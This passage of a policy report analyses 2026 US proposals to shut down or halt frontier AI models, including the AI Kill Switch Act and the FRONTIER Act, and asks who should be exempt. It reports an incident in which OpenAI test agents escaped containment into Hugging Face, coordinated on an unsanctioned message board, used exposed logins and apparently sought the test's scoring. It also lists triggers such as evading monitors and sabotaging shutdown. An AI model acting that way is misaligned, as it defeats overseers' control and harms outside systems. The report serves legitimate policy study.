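The government has two plausible arguments. One is distillation, in which a rival developer trains its own model on another model's outputs, so that access gradually gives away some of the technology. But the bureau doesn't treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The other argument, which Rozenshtein sets out, is that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. An output that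 helps someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular outputs.

Who needed an exemption would depend on which theory a court accepted. If export law covered only the weights, an order could bar Anthropic's foreign staff from handling them, but every customer could keep using the models. If it covered dangerous answers, a foreign hospital could still use Fable 5 to summarise patient records, provided the classifiers worked. The hospital would need an exemption only if all use counted as an export. Under any of these theories, the order would not cover an American criminal in the United States, because export law applies to foreigners and foreign destinations.

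### Allies and the Legion lawsuit

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allied safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis and leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks. A government investigating a dangerous model would probably want more of these testers, so an order could exempt them by name, along with the developer's staff.

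The annex did not help allies, because every organisation on it was American. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for sharing advanced models between countries. Chatham House warns that this would increase fears of a security gap between member countries and the rest.

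One customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that a model's answers are informational materials, which sanctions law protects. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not recover ground lost to competitors during the suspension.

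The harm was probably less severe than that. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Its competitors had lost Fable 5 as well. An order against a model in use for a year would be a much better test of how businesses and hospitals cope, since they would have had time to build their work around it.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Any order that lasts less than three weeks may well end without a ruling too. The company's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said businesses would face the same threat until policymakers set clear, enforceable rules (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

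### Rules for the next order

Lifting the controls did not create such rules. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a general control on models above a certain capability level, using a category it keeps for newly restricted technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered, and the department could publish the exemptions with the control. Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

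The framework under the 2 June executive order is a poor substitute. Its trusted partners receive a model before the public does, and developers can decline to take part. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the framework has no procedure for withdrawing a model already in use, so it does not determine who could keep using it. The partner lists might still help in an emergency, because the developer would already know which organisations the government trusted. A separate list would still be needed of users who could not safely do without the model.

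## The AI Kill Switch Act: emergency orders to stop serving a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create an emergency power specifically for AI on 23 July 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. They wanted a clearer legal basis than the one officials had used in June. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

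The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that published the 2020 list of essential workers. The power would not cover several kinds of company, model and incident, but the bill has no exemption for hospitals, power grids or other essential services.

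### Which companies and models it covers

Besides setting thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue, the text published by the US House of Representatives covers a company only if it operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or programming interface. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

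Because the bill mentions products that incorporate a model, it could cover a large software company that builds on another developer's model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Monique Bhargava says she thinks the bill is aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, not businesses that only use tools like ChatGPT. A hospital that only uses a model would therefore not have to build a shutdown capability, but it would still lose the model if its supplier received an order.

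The revenue test may have a gap. It counts the previous year's revenue from "such technology", which could mean one particular system. On that reading, the power would not have covered Fable 5 until at least January 2027, because Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and it earned nothing in 2025. This gap would matter because the newest models are often the most capable. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large models, since they say the bill deals with the Fable 5 case.

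The Secretary could settle the point, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of the companies and the technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Each update must consider the burden on small businesses, the models' national-security capabilities and how developers release the weights. The thresholds in the bill may therefore change.

### What could trigger an order

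The Secretary could act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
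- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a deliberate attack to find the system's weaknesses.

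The fourth trigger has no minimum level of harm. A programming agent that deleted files after its operator told it to leave them alone might qualify, although few people would think the deletion justified a national emergency order. But the Secretary could not act on a serious danger that had not yet caused an incident. If a developer's tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, that finding alone would not be enough.

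The Fable 5 case fits the triggers poorly. Officials said another company had bypassed the model's safeguards, but did not report that the model had caused deaths, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The government could argue that a model giving hacking help against its developer's instructions counts as disobedience in a "high-stakes context". Anthropic would answer that the model was obeying a user, and that getting forbidden help from a model is misuse rather than loss of control.

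### What the Secretary could order

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. These capabilities all concern serving a model. The bill does not mention training, which other bills address directly. Rep. Ted Lieu describes the same limit in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office: "We don't slow down how they build their models."

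The limit is not absolute. An order "may include" any of the four actions, so it could also include others. An order to stop all inference might also force a developer to pause post-training, which often uses answers that the model itself generates. But the developer could continue a training run for a successor model, even if it suspected that the successor would have the same fault.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and confirm that it had done so. CISA would then check by audit, inspection or technical data. The government would get no switch and no direct access to developers' servers. DW points out that the arrangement still relies on the cooperation of private companies. It would also be of little use if the developer had already lost control of its machines. The government would then have to turn to the data-centre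 operator, and the bill gives it no new power to do that.

The developer would also have to notify each operator and user, "to the extent practicable", of the order and how it might affect them. This duty would begin when the order arrived, so a hospital might learn of the order only after the model had stopped. If the hospital used the model through an appointment-booking firm, the developer might not know that the hospital was a user.

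### Who would be exempt

| Basis for exclusion | What stays outside the power | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Systems that took $100 million of computing or less, and companies that earned less than $500 million from them | A small company could keep serving a dangerous model |
| Service to others | Models that a company uses only internally | An unreleased model could stay in use inside its developer |
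| Purpose | Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use | A university could keep running a research service |
| Testing | Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing | A harmful escape from a test might not justify an order |
| Open weights, on Lieu's reading | Copies that users have downloaded | Those copies would keep running |

These are all scope exclusions. The bill contains no class exemption or list of named exemptions, and it does not let a dependent organisation apply for a waiver. The non-commercial exclusion depends on how the provider offers the model, not on who uses it, so a charitable hospital that bought access from a commercial developer would lose that access along with everyone else.

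The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the rules. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used similar wording for this duty. The emergency provision requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which refers to the danger from the model and not the harm from switching it off.

Suppose two models are equally good at hiding their actions from monitors, but one writes advertisements and the other helps three hundred hospitals prioritise emergency scans. The bill would allow the same order against both because the incidents are the same. A court might decide that an order is disproportionate if it ignores patients, but that rule is not in the text.

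A careful Secretary could still protect hospitals by using the power to suspend particular accounts to suspend every account except theirs, and CISA already works with the health sector. But the bill does not require developers to label hospital accounts in advance, so even such an order could cut off everyone, as the June order did. An exemption would be workable, though not guaranteed, if the bill required this labeling and made the Secretary weigh harm to essential services before each order.

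### Open-weight models

The bill does not mention open-weight models by name. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect them, because developers cannot repair or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded and changed. He did not rule out adding them to the bill's alert system later.

That reading fits a developer that only publishes weights, since the bill applies to companies that operate a system. It fits less well when a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for paying customers. If the model took enough computing to develop and earned the host $500 million, the host seems to meet every condition. An order could then stop the hosted service while private copies kept running. This matters because models like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from China, are quickly catching up with those of the American frontier developers, according to Lieu's office.

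One way to stop private copies of a model is through the chips they run on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. If a hospital ran a downloaded model on such chips, withdrawing the authorisation would stop the model, but it would also stop the hospital's other work on those chips unless the system could distinguish between the two.

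The gap may also help essential users. A hospital with an open-weight model on its own servers would have a fallback that no order to a frontier developer could shut off. This works only if the open-weight model does not share the fault that prompted the order. It could share that fault if, for example, it was trained on the suspended model's answers.

### Graduated measures and fallbacks

Under the bill, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to develop graded responses matched to how severe and immediate the risk was, but would not have to adopt the requirement. A company might slow the model's answers, limit user access, reduce the model's computing power or disable one capability before suspending the model or shutting it down. It might also move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

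Disabling one capability could make an exemption unnecessary. If a model had begun to break into computer networks, the developer might disconnect it from the tools it used to run code but let it keep summarising patient records. Slowing the model would be harder on essential users. A bank that checks card payments for fraud needs an answer while the customer is waiting. If the model ran at half speed, the bank would have to delay payments or let some through unchecked. The developer could serve hospitals and banks first, but the bill does not require it to.

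The developer can easily move users to an earlier version by redirecting their requests, but the change is much harder for the hospital or bank. An older model might miss kinds of tumour that the newer one found, or give the same payment a different risk score. The hospital would need to have tested the older version on its own scans and have staff ready to check more of them by hand. The bank would have to reset the score at which it blocks a payment. Neither could do this safely in the first hour of an emergency.

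The bill does not require hospitals or banks to prepare. It also does not require the developer to keep an earlier version available, although the Secretary's rules might. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this raises continuity concerns for businesses. The security executives ITPro interviewed advise businesses to list where they use AI models, identify the supplier of each one, and arrange alternatives for the most important work. Bhargava says large companies do not always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature, so this list may be hard to make.

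Some customers already have tools that can stop AI more narrowly. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account. It blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. A bank with such a tool could stop one faulty agent and leave the others running, which might give the Secretary less reason to order a wider shutdown.

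Most organisations are not ready to do this. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79 per cent said their organisation had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which published the survey, had forecast 60 per cent. It sells security software, so it benefits from finding such a gap. The survey also did not measure whether organisations could carry on without the agent.

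### An order day by day

Suppose the bill has become law and the Secretary orders a developer to stop serving a model at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. A hospital uses the model and has no fallback.

| Deadline | The developer | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, noon | Must comply "as soon as practicable", preserve records and notify users | Loses the model, perhaps before the notice arrives |
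| Wednesday 3 March, noon | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | Has no right to file its own request |
| Monday 8 March, noon | Latest time for an answer; silence counts as refusal | Has been without the model for a week |
| Friday 30 April | Last day to ask a federal appeals court for review | Has been without the model for two months, unless someone has lifted the order |

A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The developer could apparently go to court on the first day, because the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. The case would go to the appeals court in Washington. In Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, that court took a month to rule on an emergency request and more than six months to decide the main question. At that pace, the hospital would learn in September whether the March order was lawful.

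The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for restoring the model. Only the company can seek review, and it might prefer to settle quietly with the government, as Anthropic did in June. The hospital would then depend on negotiations it had no part in.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine would be about 11 per cent of that. A model earning more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more than the maximum fine.

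The fine would also take time to impose, because the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Meanwhile, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a judge would be much riskier for a developer than paying the fine. Companies that broke the bill's other rules, such as the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, would face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

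The bill is surprisingly lenient towards technical failure. If a defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as if it had not happened. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might escape a fine by repairing it four weeks later.

### Would the Hugging Face incident have triggered an order?

Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well the models could exploit software flaws. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models combined flaws in OpenAI's research environment with others in Hugging Face's systems and reached a live database that held solutions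 to the test.

The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An opinion article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), adds that the models went unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other online services.

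The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which would give OpenAI a good defence over the incident the sponsors say the bill addresses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI had only begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June, so the revenue test might have excluded that model too.

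The government's best reply would be that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were outside OpenAI's control. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. Anthropic and Meta later had similar incidents during cybersecurity tests, so the exclusion might cover the type of incident that made the bill urgent. Legislators could close this gap by excluding an incident only if its effects stay inside the test environment.

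The part of the definition about pursuing an unintended goal probably fits, though this is also disputed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the system did what its operators had directed it to do. OpenAI had prompted the models to exploit software, but it did not intend them to attack another company. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

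Even if the Secretary had had the power, an order might have come too late. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, and the models were loose for four days. A duty to report within hours and provide a fuller account later would be more useful in an emergency.

The right order would have required OpenAI to stop inference for the agents in the test. No customer depended on those agents, so no hospital would have needed an exemption. An order to stop serving GPT-5.6 Sol to the public would have cut off customers without stopping the unreleased model.

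### Supporters and critics

Supporters point out that no law requires developers to be able to switch off their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the power to a car's brakes and expects companies with reliable controls to sell to more demanding customers. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though this does not show what voters think should happen to a hospital that uses a model that is shut down.

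Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half thought AI development should pause.

Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. A government able to shut off an information service could threaten free speech, and similar fears helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. The Act would require companies to be able to suspend an account that poses a risk of breaking the law or their terms of service. This gives some support to the worry, since neither kind of violation has much to do with rogue AI. The Secretary could still give an order only after a covered incident, but companies would have to build the tool in advance.

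Thierer also expects companies to do only what the government's minimum standard requires. He objects that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the bill applies only to companies with very large revenues and does not restrict their training. An actual shutdown would hurt American developers more, especially if customers moved to foreign models during it and did not return.

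Other critics doubt that a switch would work. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A developer locked out of its servers could not carry out the Secretary's order, so there would have to be a separate way to cut off the machines. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a security company, told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Her point applies mainly to models that run on users' own devices, because a frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers is much easier to stop.

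### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill in September. The AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to Anews, Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it.

Without a government order, no exemptions would be needed. The company would decide whether hospitals kept the model, based on its contracts, its fear of lawsuits and its own judgment of the danger. It would know its customers better than the Secretary does and could act within minutes, but it would lose revenue by stopping, so it might wait too long. The bill would not help if the government and the developer disagreed about the danger, as they did over Fable 5.

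Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. As Kennedy described the bill, the duty would fall on whoever sold the advanced model, so doctors would not have to build a kill switch, but a company that sold its own advanced model for checking prescriptions might have to.

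The AI Kill Switch Act largely settles Paul's question about who must build a switch, since few makers of medical software earn $500 million a year from a frontier model. It does not address the harder question of what happens to the doctor when the developer uses the switch. If the prescription checker depends on a suspended model, it will stop working no matter how small its maker is, and the doctor will need another way to catch dangerous drug combinations.

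### Where the bills stand

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Paul blocked the request and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry from the floor in one day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox News that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything.

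Rand Paul's objection to unanimous consent blocked only a shortcut to passing the bill, though The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that he had killed it. Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

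Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, they would normally need four Republican votes to end debate on the bill and eleven to override a veto. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier AI safety, including mandatory kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

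## Proposals to halt training, and the work they would let continue

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that had to take a model offline could keep training its successor. Several other proposals from 2026 would let the government stop development. They need fewer exemptions for outsiders, since few people outside the developer depend on a training run hour to hour. The difficult exemptions are mostly for the developer's own work and for other computing that resembles training.

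### What stopping a run costs

A hospital notices within minutes when a model it uses is shut down, but a training run has no users yet, and the developer can usually resume it. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other values needed to resume. If it saves one every hour and a shutdown order arrives fifty minutes after the last save, the developer loses at most fifty minutes of computing. The developer still has to guard the checkpoint, because it is a working model, even if unfinished.

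Some post-training is harder to interrupt cleanly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights according to how well it did. If those tasks involve agents with access to tools, the developer has to stop the agents too and check what they left running.

Idle hardware is the most visible cost. If a developer rented 100,000 chips for a run at $2 per chip per hour, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over 45 days. The loss would often be smaller, because a developer ordered to halt one run could still use the chips to serve its existing models.

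A delay may cost a developer more than the chips do if competitors keep training, though at least one developer has chosen to delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first long training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic could choose when to wait, whereas an order might arrive after a developer had already rented the chips and assembled the staff.

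A halt can also stop safety research, because researchers train small models to study how faults arise and retrain large ones to remove them. Anthropic had to train a new classifier before the Commerce Department would let Fable 5 return in June, so a ban on all training would have prevented the repair.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of these proposals is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

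The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
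- evade the control of its developer or user

"Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending, so the Secretary could act before an incident, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require one first. If tests showed that a half-trained model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Secretary could stop the training run.

The power would also cover unreleased models and, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, does not exclude testing. It could therefore apply to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the Secretary showed a risk of far greater harm than that incident caused.

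The bill covers any developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model, whatever its revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including post-training. A developer partway through training, with 4 × 10²⁵ of a planned 2 × 10²⁶ operations done, could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The government would answer that the bill covers "development" and companies that have "initiated" training. The government's reading is probably better.

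An Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods allowed developers to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the power would not cover that model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act avoids this problem because it defines frontier models by what they can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, but no power to stop it. A capability test has a drawback for a training halt, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

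### How long a FRONTIER order would last

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.

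If the Secretary stops a run on 1 March 2027, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order ends on 15 April at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July unless renewed. Together, the two orders could stop the run for 135 days before any renewal.

Before a final order, the developer can go to court only with a constitutional claim. This limit matters less for training than for deployment, because a developer with a checkpoint can wait 45 days more easily than a hospital that uses the model. But the same procedure applies to orders against deployment, and only the developer can request the hearing.

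Each order must state a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also specify how. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted in whole or in part, and must receive an answer within 14 days. Lifting an order in part could work like a waiver for a particular experiment or customer.

A violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. In the invented example, the maximum fine is about twice the daily cost of leaving the chips idle, so a developer would usually lose less by complying. Finishing a model before a competitor might still be worth more than the fine, but anyone who deliberately broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison.

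The bill would prevent presidents from using other laws to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action like Lutnick's June letter would be unenforceable if it were based substantially on that risk. A president could still act for another reason, such as foreign ownership, so lawyers would probably dispute the real reason for an order.

### What a FRONTIER order would leave running

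The bill does not list exempt operations, but an order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" or to particular purposes. The Secretary could stop a developer from using a model to train its successor while letting the developer's security staff use the model to look for intruders. An order could also allow development to continue only in a building with specified safeguards.

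This gives the Secretary more precise tools than the AI Kill Switch Act, although using them is optional. The bill does not require the Secretary to consider harm to hospitals, utilities or safety research. It also makes an order broader unless the Secretary writes otherwise, because it automatically extends to two kinds of related model:

- versions that someone makes by changing the suspended model's weights, for example by fine-tuning (post-training a finished model for a particular job)
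- new models that someone trains substantially on its outputs or weights after the order arrives

These rules stop a developer from copying a dangerous model into a new one. But they could also stop the developer from building better safeguards. A classifier learns to recognise dangerous requests from examples, and the developer might generate many of these examples with the suspended model, in which case the order would also cover the classifier. An order meant to be lifted after a repair should therefore exempt the training needed for that repair.

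A FRONTIER order would bind affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helped the developer continue. A cloud provider that learned of the order could not keep the forbidden run going, but it could still serve its other customers, because the order would apply to a named model rather than to the chips.

### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a stronger bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Jacobs described its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). She mentioned no exemptions in her statement.

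*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law. Most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Government evaluators inside the companies would then test models before the developers used them internally or released them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or how much computing and other input the developer used to build them. It could require a set level of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. A speed limit needs fewer exemptions than a halt, because safety work and small experiments can continue under it. But progress is hard to measure, because a developer could stay below a computing limit and still advance rapidly through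 better algorithms, and tests of a model's capabilities may miss some of them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement applies to release, so a developer could apparently finish training a model before anyone decided whether the public could have it. The requirement would offer less protection if the main danger comes from models that developers use internally.

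### Anthropic's draft and the court showing

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable danger that the model would soon kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

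The harm thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary could not act alone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. It also notes that the law would regulate Anthropic, which wrote the draft.

A judge would give the developer an independent check on the evidence, which Anthropic lacked in June when officials explained their concern only verbally. A judge could also hear how an order would affect hospitals and write an exception. However, this review would delay the order. Waiting a few days may be acceptable if officials fear what a model will be able to do after another month of training, but much less so if the unfinished model is already breaking into computers during its training exercises.

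| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Required showing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger, in Jacobs's words | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Developer needs approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
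| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws survive, but its full text was still unreleased on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bills already introduced will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

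### Pauses, bans and the data-centre moratorium

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would make companies suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. This general pause would not depend on finding that a particular model is dangerous. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee the industry. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders intends to bring the legislation back in January.

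The bill's definition of superintelligence would largely determine which systems are exempt. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a summary saying the bill covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those capable enough to dominate people or overthrow the government. A program that only reads medical scans would presumably fall outside the definition, even if it reads them better than any doctor.

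General-purpose models are harder to classify. Current models exceed most people at many tasks but fail at some easy ones, so a regulator would have to decide which abilities count. If "match" meant matching an average person at most office work, the permanent ban might cover models that hospitals already use.

Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He suggests that developers might instead wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The model could presumably do other work during the wait. The developer is well placed to enforce this restriction because the work of building a successor happens on its own computers. The restriction would still need a rule for ordinary programming, since code that a model writes for a customer's product may later help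 with AI research.

Sanders's other proposal, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause the construction of new data centres until national safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment are in place. Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill is unlikely to advance. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would amount to surrendering to China.

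A moratorium on building data centres would let existing ones keep training and serving models, so current users would need no exemption. It would limit training gradually, as developers ran out of room for larger runs. It could also make a later emergency harder to manage, because if a shutdown closed one data centre, fewer spare sites would be available to take over a hospital's computing.

### A draft treaty with fixed limits

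A halt in one country would leave others free to continue training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a draft treaty that would apply to many countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

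The draft sets limits on computing:

- It allows training runs below 10²² operations without special monitoring.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must declare their runs and accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, it bans training. The limit for post-training an existing model is 10²³.

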